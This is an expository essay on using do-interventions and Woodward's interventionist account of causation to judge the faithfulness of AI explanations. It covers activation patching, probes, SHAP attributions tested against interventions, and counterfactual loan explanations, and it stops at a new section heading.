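# Do-Interventions as the Standard for Judging Explanations of AI Models

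## Interventions, the do-operator and faithfulness

A neural network computes its output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell by reading the numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore build explanations: a heat map over the input words (a feature attribution), a score for how much a concept mattered, a diagram of the internal parts that produce the behavior (a circuit), or a written account by the model itself. Any of these can be wrong. Researchers often test an explanation by forcing part of the input or the internal computation to a new value and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a heat map highlights "terrible" as the reason for a negative verdict on a film review, replacing that word should make the verdict less negative.

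The method rests on the interventionist account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed into its current form. On this account, X causes Y if a suitable manipulation of X would change Y. Many researchers treat the measured change in a model's output under such a manipulation as a *reference effect*, a ground truth for scoring explanations, and call an explanation *faithful* when it predicts these effects correctly. Others reject this standard, and even its supporters disagree about what to manipulate. Much of the disagreement is about what "suitable" means, which the causal theory defines fairly exactly.

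### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. This is the usual definition of faithfulness, and it does not mention causes. An interpretation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce convincing prose, but nothing in its training ties that prose to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

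Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out some natural ways of testing for faithfulness. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems too strong for a hand-built toy model, but it holds for the models people want explained. Checking whether explanations make users better at their task does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was arbitrary.

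Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "reasoning process" has no standard definition, so faithfulness is assessed with tests instead. In one family of tests, called *erasure*, researchers remove the words that a heat map ranks highest and check that the decision changes, or remove the lowest-ranked words and check that it does not. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they decline to endorse. They also want faithfulness to be judged by degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two, and a yes-or-no criterion would rule out every method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through different proxies, whose results can vary across tasks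 and models.

An erasure test is a crude intervention in which someone changes a word and observes the output. The definition of an intervention determines what such a test can establish.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes. Diaz-Uriarte, Ríos-Arroyo and Johnston (2026), in *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models*, set out the standard formal version. It has four ingredients: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; a function for each member of V,

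v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, or *parents*; and a probability distribution over U. One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from every parent to its child. The equals sign has a direction here. Air pressure determines what a barometer shows, and although algebra allows one to solve the equation for the pressure, the barometer does not determine the weather.

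The *do-operator* describes what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The operation do(X = x) replaces X's own equation with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

A small example shows why this differs from observing that X equals x. Toss a fair coin Z, and let two lamps X and Y copy the result, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

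- Before: Z = coin toss; X = Z; Y = Z.
- After do(X = 1): Z = coin toss; X = 1; Y = Z.

If we see that lamp X is on, we can infer that the coin came up 1 and that lamp Y is on too, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1. But we learn nothing about the coin by wiring lamp X to stay on. Lamp Y still copies the coin, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5, the same as before the intervention. Without intervention the lamps always match, but neither causes the other. Setting the coin to 1 does turn lamp Y on, so P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) = 1.

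*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (Lemberger and Oblin, 2020) generalises the calculation by writing the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable conditional on its parents. For the lamps, the product is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | z). An intervention on X deletes the factor P(x | z) and fixes X at the chosen value. This leaves P(z) × P(y | z), and summing over the two sides of the coin gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If a variable has no parents in the model, the intervention has no dependence to remove, so seeing its value and setting it give the same answer. In the paper's informal example, someone who has watched how an air pump's speed relates to the pressure in a room can predict the pressure at a speed they choose.

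People do confuse intervening with conditioning in practice, even when they have a fitted computer model. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues give an example using models that infer the order in which tumours acquire mutations. Mutation A occurs with probability 0.5 and mutation B with probability 0.3, while C can occur only after A, with probability 0.7. Tumours with B alone make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the total. Blocking C with a drug leaves that share at 15%, because a tumour without A could never have acquired C. Discarding all tumours that carry C and rescaling the rest instead removes 35% of cases and raises the B-only share to 0.15/0.65, about 23%, which wrongly suggests that the drug makes such tumours more common.

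Observational data can also fail to distinguish one causal structure from another, no matter how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with two linear systems. With all coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the first is Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + V, where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 2X + W, where W = U + V. The second system consists of Y = X + U and this new equation, and it implies exactly the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But if an intervention raises Y by one unit, Z rises by one unit in the first system and doesn't change in the second. On the interventionist account, the true causal model is the one that correctly predicts the effect of this intervention.

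### Modularity, and hard and soft interventions

Replacing one equation predicts the result of a real manipulation only if the other equations still hold afterward. Pearl calls this requirement *modularity*. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and in his words "it is conceivable to change one such relationship without changing the others". Modularity can fail. For example, tying down a boiler's safety valve may burst the boiler, after which none of the old equations for pressure and temperature apply. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues stress that modularity is an assumption about the system under study, and that a model's good fit does not guarantee it.

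The do-operator is a *hard* intervention. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) defines a hard intervention as one that severs a variable from its parents and sets its value by a new, outside mechanism. That mechanism can be a constant or something random, such as a second, independent coin toss that sets lamp X. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable responds to its parents but keeps the dependence. For example, an electrician could make lamp X unreliable, so that it matches the coin nine times in ten. The arrow from Z to X remains, and seeing lamp X on is still evidence about lamp Y, but weaker evidence, because P(Y=1 | X=1) falls from 1 to 0.9. Both kinds of intervention are possible in neural networks. Overwriting an internal number with zero is hard, while adding a fixed amount to the number the network computed is soft, because the result still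 varies with the input.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. At the first, association, we ask what seeing X tells us about Y. At the second, intervention, we ask what setting X would do to Y. Data on X and Y alone can't answer the second question. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* makes this point for ecologists, who must either run the experiment or supply a causal model in its place.

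*Counterfactuals* make up the top level. They concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Suppose the coin came up 0 and both lamps stayed dark. If someone had forced lamp X on during that toss, the probability that lamp Y would have been lit is 0. The interventional question gave 0.5. The answers differ because the dark lamps show that the coin came up 0, and a counterfactual keeps that result fixed while changing X. The distinction matters for explanations of single predictions, since a user who asks why a model rejected *this* application is asking about one case with its background held fixed.

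### Woodward's conditions

Tying causes to manipulation is an old idea, and philosophers mostly disliked it. R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and Georg Henrik von Wright defended versions between 1940 and 1971, and in 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price defined a cause as an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect. Critics objected that the definition is circular, because manipulating something is already a way of causing it to change, and that the moon moved the tides long before there were any agents. Economists also used the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* link hypothetical experiments to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an outside manipulation by removing the manipulated variable's equation. Pearl turned this into a general calculus in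 the 1990s. Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) gave the philosophical account without referring to human action, so a lightning strike can be an intervention if it has the right causal history.

What the right history consists of is easiest to see from manipulations that lack it. Let X be a barometer reading, Y a storm, and I whatever does the manipulating, here an experimenter's hand on the needle. In the form in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, drawing on Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, the conditions are these:

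1. I is the only cause of X. While the hand holds the needle, air pressure has no further say in where it points.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Drug trials run into this problem when patients recover because someone gave them a pill, whatever was in it.
3. I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route bypassing X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match will find that "low" readings still precede storms.
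4. I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path from I through X to Y. The pressure must not drop while the hand moves the needle.

White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, quote a later list of Woodward's in which the last condition is slightly different and closer to modularity. It requires that the manipulation not alter the *relationship* between Y and its other causes off the path.

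Woodward also requires the causal claim itself to be *invariant*. A generalisation that links X to Y describes a causal relation if, and only if, it continues to hold under at least one intervention that changes X and, according to the generalisation, also changes Y. "When the barometer falls, a storm follows" holds for ordinary observations but fails when someone pushes the needle down. van der Galiën (2018), in *Making Things Happen*, a thesis that shares its title with the book it examines, explains that Woodward meant invariance to replace exceptionless laws of nature, which most everyday causal relations are not. Invariance comes in degrees, so a rule that holds only over a limited range can still be causal within it, which is about the most we can expect from a short description of a large network.

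Pearl's and Woodward's definitions usually give the same results, but Pearl starts from a complete model. He defines an intervention on X as a change to X's equation that leaves all other mechanisms intact, including any that lead from X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as potentially circular if the aim is to define what it means for X to cause Y. Woodward always defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y, and his conditions don't mention the link between X and Y. His account is still circular in a wider sense, since it explains one causal relation using others, but an experimenter can apply it without already knowing whether X causes Y.

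Pearl's "causal effect" is the whole distribution of Y once X has been set, whereas the definition that fits Woodward's conditions compares two settings of X. In the equation Y = 2X + U with U = 5, do(X = 1) gives Y = 7, but 5 of that comes from U. Comparing X = 1 with X = 0 gives an effect of 7 − 5 = 2. Reference effects are normally differences of this kind. If the equation is not linear, the size of the difference can depend on the values of Y's other causes, so an effect has to be reported with its context. For example, the word "not" may reverse a verdict in one sentence and leave it unchanged in another.

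Pearl's and Woodward's accounts can also differ on whether an intervention has to be possible. Pearl's formalism sets the variable without specifying how. Woodward's conditions raise the question of what could set it, and perhaps nothing could move the moon without also directly affecting the tides. Woodward still allows this case because Newtonian theory specifies what would happen if something did. In software, a programmer can easily overwrite any number in a running network, but whether doing so meets Woodward's four conditions is a separate question.

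### Causes that cancel, and the other "faithfulness"

A single intervention on X can leave Y unchanged even when X is a cause of Y. Suppose X acts on Y both directly and through Z, with Z = X and Y = −2X + 2Z. Raising X by one lowers Y by two directly and raises it by two through Z, so X has no *total* effect on Y. But raising X by one while holding Z fixed lowers Y by two, so X is still a *direct* cause. Geneticists see a similar pattern when disabling a gene switches on a backup, so they disable the backup first and then vary the main gene. Likewise, if removing part of a neural network doesn't change its output, the part may have no effect on the output, or other parts may be compensating for its removal.

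"Faithfulness" has two largely unrelated meanings. Researchers in *causal discovery*, who try to recover causal graphs from data, use it for the statistical assumption that the variables show no independence beyond what the graph's structure forces on them. Exact cancellation violates this assumption, because X and Y then look unrelated although an arrow joins them. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* uses the word in this sense. In work on explaining AI models, faithfulness is a property of an explanation.

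### From causal models to trained models

White and Garcez apply Woodward's account directly to machine learning. They argue that the values of the input features cause the prediction, and that a satisfactory explanation needs an approximately true, invariant equation relating the two. A single "what if" is not enough. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000, fails to get a loan, and learns that the system would have approved him at $35,000. That does not tell him whether the system ignores salary until it reaches $35,000, or whether $34,000 and an MBA would have been enough.

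White and Garcez's program, CLEAR, fits such an equation near one input and then checks it against the model. In one example from a standard income dataset, the network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's recorded marital status to "married", while keeping the other entries fixed, raised the network's output to 0.57. CLEAR's equation had predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04. The reference effect is 0.31, and the equation is scored by how close its estimate comes to that. The score depends on the assumption, which White and Garcez state openly, that each feature can change independently of the rest. In the population, marriage is associated with age and much else.

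Researchers can make the same kind of check inside the network. An *activation* is a number or vector that a network computes internally while processing an input. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, such as a run on a sentence that differs by a single word.

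## The case for intervention on the model as ground truth

Ablation and activation patching are do-operations that a programmer can carry out, and this is the main argument for treating their results as ground truth. A trained network's equations are its code, so anyone with a copy can replace one equation, run the rest and read off the result. Doctors and economists do not know the structural equations of the systems they study, so they have to estimate an intervention's effect from observations, or run an experiment on one group of people and hope the result carries over to others.

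### A causal model that anyone can run

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

The input X is the only background variable. The layers f1, f2 and f3 are the equations for the other variables, which are the hidden activations H1 and H2 and the output Y. Nothing inside the network is random, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

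Determinism also puts counterfactuals within reach. A doctor who has given a patient a drug can't go back and see how the same patient would have fared without it. A network can process the same input twice, with and without a change, and the difference between the two outputs is the effect in that one case. In the example of the two lamps, answering the counterfactual question meant first working out how the coin had landed. Here the input plays the part of the coin, and the researcher has it on file. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so researchers compare the probabilities of words rather than the words themselves.)

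Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can intervene anywhere in it to any precision. They compare this to a physicist who could move every atom at will. But researchers still don't understand the network until they have a description of it short enough to grasp, which an explanation provides. Running the full network under interventions is a direct way to check whether that description is right, unless one accepts the objection that networks are mathematical objects and so have no causes.

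### Predicting the output without causing it

Consider a network with one input, two activations and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = x, y = 3·h1.

If x = 2, the activations h1 and h2 are both 2 and the output y is 6. On every input, y is three times h1 and also three times h2, so either activation predicts y without error. Someone who fits y = a·h1 + b·h2 to recorded runs can choose any a and b that add up to 3, and more recordings will not narrow the choice. Two interventions determine a and b. With x = 2, do(h1 = 0) lowers y from 6 to 0, while do(h2 = 0) leaves y at 6, so a is 3 and b is 0.

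Changing the input x from 2 to 0 changes both activations at once, so someone who can only edit inputs will learn that x matters but not which activation carries its influence.

This is a familiar problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. A probe on h2 would predict y perfectly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond makes no use of the word. Philosophers of science have long discussed similar cases. White and Garcez retell one in which every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, John Jones takes them, and so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but he would still avoid pregnancy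 if he stopped taking the pills.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this difference into their terms. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations, over some stated distribution of inputs. The second requirement is stricter, since two algorithms can reach the same answer by different steps, but read literally it still isn't strict enough. The false explanation "h1 = x, h2 = x, y = 3·h2" gives the right output and the right value for both activations on every input, and is wrong only about what would happen if someone changed h1 or h2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be causal, but their definition ensures this only if the values are also compared under interventions.

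### Woodward's conditions in software

Clamping an activation to zero and editing a word or table entry in the input are two common manipulations worth checking against Woodward's four conditions.

Woodward requires the manipulation to be the only cause of the variable's value. A clamp meets this requirement because the new line of code replaces the value that the earlier layers computed. An edited input also meets it, since no part of the model comes before the input. *Steering*, in which the programmer adds an amount to an activation, does not strictly meet it. It is a soft intervention, meaning that the earlier layers still affect the activation's value.

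The manipulation must also affect the output only through the variable. A clamp meets this condition because it writes to one place in memory, and its influence has to pass through that place. Tools that change more than that can violate the condition. For example, some methods translate a layer's whole activation vector into another format and back with small errors, which shift the output even if the researcher has changed nothing of interest. Input edits violate the condition more often. Replacing "terrible" with a placeholder removes a word but also adds an odd symbol, and the model may be responding to the symbol.

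The third condition is that the choice of manipulation must not depend on something else that affects the output, and the experimenter controls whether it holds. Always clamping to zero is safe, and so is drawing the new value at random. But if an editor softens "terrible" only in reviews that are otherwise mild, the edited reviews will get better verdicts than the unedited ones partly because they were milder to begin with. Comparing each review with its own edited version removes this bias, although the average effect will describe only mild reviews.

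The last condition is that causes of the output that are not on the path from the variable stay the same. Clamping an activation doesn't change the rest of its layer, and later activations change only as a result of the clamp. The remaining code and weights also stay the same, so modularity is a fact about the program, whereas it has to be assumed for boilers and tumours. A clamped value may still be off-distribution, in which case the old equations operate on numbers they never normally receive. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, though some entries may depend on each other by definition, as age and date of birth do. Deleting a word from a sentence, however, moves every later word one position earlier.

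So a careful programmer can meet all four conditions when intervening on a number in memory. But researchers usually want to know the effect of a concept such as sentiment, not of the number itself. As Millière and Buckner explain, single neurons often encode information about several concepts. Zeroing such a neuron to remove one concept also disturbs the others, so the manipulation can affect the output by a route that bypasses the intended concept, even though every route passes through the neuron.

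### Ambiguous manipulation

A related problem arises when the variable of interest is a summary of other variables. The standard example, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers once thought total cholesterol determined the risk of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found less. The current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, and a diet can raise the total by raising either.

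Suppose the risk of heart disease equals LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 60 has a total cholesterol of 180 and a risk of 60. A diet that raises the total to 200 by adding 20 to LDL increases the risk to 80, but one that adds 20 to HDL instead lowers it to 40. The effect of do(total = 200) therefore depends on how the total is raised, which is why Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation *ambiguous*. Careful data analysis will not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, under one interpretation of an intervention on the total, a causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease is invalid whichever way the arrow points, even though the two are correlated.

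Many proposed variables in neural networks are summaries of this sort, because networks tend to spread a concept over many activations. Suppose researchers define "positivity" as p = h1 + h2, while the output is y = h1 − h2. Starting from h1 = h2 = 1, they can lower p from 2 to 0 by setting h1 to −1, which gives y = −2, or by setting h2 to −1, which gives y = 2. Two laboratories could therefore report opposite effects of positivity even if both measured correctly.

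One remedy is to state the manipulation in terms of the activations. In Asiaee's framework, anyone who proposes a simple high-level model must also supply a rule that translates each change in its variables into a change inside the network, and the test applies to the model and the rule together. Researchers can also check whether the ambiguity matters by setting p to the same value in several ways and comparing the outputs. If the output were y = 2·(h1 + h2), for example, every way of setting p to 0 would give y = 0, so positivity would be a good causal variable.

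### Scoring an explanation

Once researchers have said what they will manipulate and how, they can score an explanation. They choose a distribution D over inputs and a distribution Π over interventions. They draw an input and an intervention, ask what effect the explanation predicts, run the model with and without the intervention, and record the discrepancy d between the predicted and observed effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over many draws, this gives

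faithfulness = 1 − E[d(predicted effect, observed effect)].

In the same small network with x = 2, let d be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose Π assigns equal probability to do(h1 = 0) and do(h2 = 0). The explanation "y = 3·h1" predicts changes of −6 and 0, both correct, so it scores 1. The explanation "y = 3·h2" predicts 0 and −6, both wrong, so it scores 0. Now suppose that nine in ten draws from Π set the input to x = 0 instead. Both explanations predict the result of that change correctly, so the false one now scores 0.9. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless Π is reported with it.

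Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, apply a score of this kind to written explanations. A language model explains why a game-playing network took some action. An evaluator model then reads the explanation, proposes five changes to the game state, and infers from the explanation which action the network would take after each one. The researchers run the network on the altered states and count how many of the predicted actions occur. Over 41 scenarios, explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. The researchers' own system drafts an explanation, tests its claims by editing the game state, and then writes the final version. It scored 0.46 for faithfulness, against 0.20 for the best alternative. When they replaced the tests with a step in which the language model only reflected on its draft, the score fell to 0.18.

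Even 0.46 means that most of the predicted actions did not happen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also a little uneven, because the changes to the game come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may face easier tests. Their system also counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. That conclusion is premature when another feature could have produced the same action instead.

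### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers usually estimate these scores from a few thousand runs and report a single number. Asiaee's complaint is that they often watch the number as it accumulates, stop when it looks good, or go looking for failures along the way. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for any of this. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, a standard bound due to Hoeffding guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate is within

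√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 0.043. The guarantee lapses if the researcher checks after every hundred runs and stops at a favourable moment.

Certified Interventional Fidelity uses *confidence sequences* instead. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each n. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. The resulting intervals are wider, extending 0.095 either side of the estimate at 1,000 runs.

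A tighter method assigns an imaginary gambler to each candidate value m of the true average. After each run, the gambler wins or loses money on a bet that would be fair if m were correct. The method rejects m if the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold, because the chance of that ever happening in a fair game is at most 5%. When the scores vary little from run to run, the money of gamblers betting against wrong values grows quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this typically cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

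Researchers can also use the method to search for failures. They draw some interventions from Π and the rest from a distribution that favours suspected weak points, then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so that the score still refers to Π. This helps find failures, but confirming a good explanation can take more runs. In one case, the number needed rose from 64 to 131.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Four techniques replaced its second hidden layer of 512 units with a smaller version of 64, 128 or 256 units, and each smaller version served as a proposed explanation of the original. Each trial used two images. In both the original and the smaller network, Asiaee took each retained unit and, with probability p, replaced its activation on one image with its activation on the other. The score was the share of trials in which the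 two networks predicted the same digit. With p = 0.5, the best explanation scored 0.689, well below the target of 0.90. With p = 0.1, the same explanation scored 0.990, and 64 runs were enough to certify that its true score was at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 using the simpler bound.

The change from 0.689 to 0.990 seems more important than the saving in runs. It came from changing only Π, from swapping half of the retained units to swapping a tenth of them, while the network and the explanation stayed the same. The measure of disagreement also mattered at p = 0.5. In one comparison, counting different digits gave 0.674, while measuring the distance between the two sets of probabilities gave 0.578. At p = 0.2 or lower, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

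A second experiment used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already proposed circuits for this task, consisting of *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. Asiaee copied the activations of a circuit's heads from a run on the normal sentence into a run on a corrupted one and measured what fraction of the normal preference for "Mary" this restored. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 runs for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head one. Because the 3-head circuit scored almost as well as the 13-head one, the score is not a sensitive test of which heads belong in the explanation.

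Asiaee states that the guarantee covers only the estimate, for whatever measure and Π the researcher chose, and does not establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure. In the small network above, a researcher whose draws were mostly input edits could certify a score of nearly 0.9 for the false explanation.

### SHAP scores tested against interventions

If interventions are the ground truth, researchers can use them to check less demanding methods. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, do this for *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. They mostly label a feature by looking at the texts that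 activate it most strongly, which is only evidence of association.

The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 32,768 features for the activations at its seventh layer, and SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict a sentence's label from the features. A linear probe reached 76.1% accuracy. A small neural network reached 73.5% using only the 116 features that had non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. Three methods then assigned each feature a share of the probe's output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input use the slope of the output with respect to each feature.

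Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the reference effects by intervening on the language model. They either set a feature to zero (ablation) or added an amount scaled to the feature's usual size (steering), then converted the features back into activations and let the model continue. The effect was the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Because converting activations into features and back is inexact, their baseline was a run with the conversion but no edit.

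They tested separately whether large attributions went with large effects (importance) and whether the signs of the attributions matched the directions of the effects. Both measures are rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for steering all 116 features at the last word. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

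| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Small network | Size of weights in the probe | −0.011 | not applicable |

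For a linear probe, the three attribution methods are algebraically the same, so the first row is one result rather than three. Even the significant importance results are modest and fragile. When the researchers steered the features at every word instead of only the last, none of the small network's results remained significant after correction. In ten random draws of 20 features each, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. Single draws could be badly misleading. One gave SHAP an importance correlation of −0.298 with the small network, while the ten-draw average was 0.189.

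The attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the interventions. On the small network, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is no evidence that they are causally faithful, which seems right regardless of the rest of the experiment.

They also used ablation on 100 sentences to compare attributions averaged over many sentences with attributions calculated for one sentence at a time. The single-sentence scores at first looked far better on importance, at 0.414 against −0.269 for the linear probe. But most of the averaged method's top features were inactive in any given sentence, and zeroing an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features only, the single-sentence scores lost their advantage for the linear probe and did worse for the small network, at 0.077 against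 0.371. The single-sentence scores still did better on direction, with correlations of 0.144 and 0.094, but mainly because the averaged scores did so badly, at −0.311 and −0.438.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether their set-up could detect a real effect by building sentence pairs in which they knew the cause of the change. In some pairs they deleted the only emotional word, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful". The model's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well after an addition (0.792, where 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all after a deletion (0.520). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

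A low correlation in these results may come from the probe rather than from SHAP, because the attributions describe the probe while the reference effects describe the language model. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average, which is exactly how much the probe's output would fall if someone replaced the activation with that average. By the interventionist standard, SHAP is therefore perfectly faithful to the linear probe. But a probe can rely on features that the model ignores, like h2 in the small network above, and then a correct attribution for the probe is wrong for the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because users want to know about the model.

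SHAP values for the linear probe may have predicted direction poorly for an even simpler reason. Averaged over sentences, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the gap between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from a random split of the same data, so the gap is mostly sampling noise and its sign carries almost no information. This would explain why the probe's raw weight, which lacks that noise, predicted direction much better. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that attributions calculated on a probe are a poor guide to what a feature does in the model, at least for this model, layer and task. Only interventions on the model revealed this mismatch.

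### Why one changed input is not enough

A bank that rejects a loan application can search for a small change to the application that would have led to approval, and give that change as the explanation. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such *counterfactual explanations* in 2017, and they are now common. The interventionist account supports them only in part, even though each one reports a real experiment on the model.

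Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies Woodward's definition of a direct cause: an input is a cause if changing it in some way while holding all the other inputs fixed changes the output. In his example, Sara is 25, earns $60,000, has $20,000 in savings and owes $200,000. The bank's model rejects her, and she learns that it would have approved her if she had earned $4,000 more, saved $4,000 more, or been six years younger. Each change involves a single input, so each identifies a cause. If the output changes only when several inputs change together, Baron treats the group as one variable and each member as part of a cause. He concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some causal information.

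That conclusion is a little too easy to reach. If changing income alone would flip the decision, then so would changing income and postcode together, even if the model ignores postcodes. On Baron's wording, the postcode would count as part of a cause. The definition does not exclude such irrelevant features, though searching for the smallest change usually will.

Baron's main criticism is that counterfactual explanations cannot guarantee complete information because they favor small changes. Sara might also have been approved with no debt, but paying off $200,000 is a large change, so it would not make the list. A bank could exploit this preference. Baron imagines Alex, who suspects that the model rejected him because of his race. If the bank measures distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or savings, race will never appear among the nearest changes,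 however much it affects the decision. Baron would therefore give people a full list of causes for contesting a decision and a separate list of practical changes for next time. The full list requires testing inputs in groups as well as singly, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Baron concedes that someone would still have to show that this is computationally feasible.

White and Garcez argue that counterfactual instances explain little, even when they are accurate. They also ask for an equation relating X to Y, following Woodward's definition of an explanation, which is more demanding than his definition of a cause. The equation must give the actual value of Y from the actual value of X, and must also correctly give a different value of Y under some intervention on X. Without an equation, the person receiving the explanation doesn't learn how important each cause is relative to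 the others, what form its influence takes, or how the causes interact.

The two papers are compatible because Baron asks whether a counterfactual identifies a cause, while White and Garcez ask whether it explains the decision. Under the general score, one input that flips the output is a single draw from Π with its observed effect. It contains no prediction about any other draw, so it can't be tested against the model's behaviour under another intervention. Mr Jones's counterfactual can be checked only at $35,000, whereas CLEAR's equation also makes predictions for other interventions, and their error can be measured, such as the 0.04 for marriage.

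## Setting an input feature or conditioning on it

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. To calculate an input's share, researchers compare the model's output with and without that input. A model trained on ten inputs won't run on nine, so they have to replace the removed input's value with others. They can condition, using values that usually accompany the inputs they kept, or intervene, using values drawn regardless of those inputs. When inputs are correlated, the two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which is right. Most of the argument concerns SHAP, the method that Xie and Al-Moubayed tested on film reviews.

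### Shapley values and the value function

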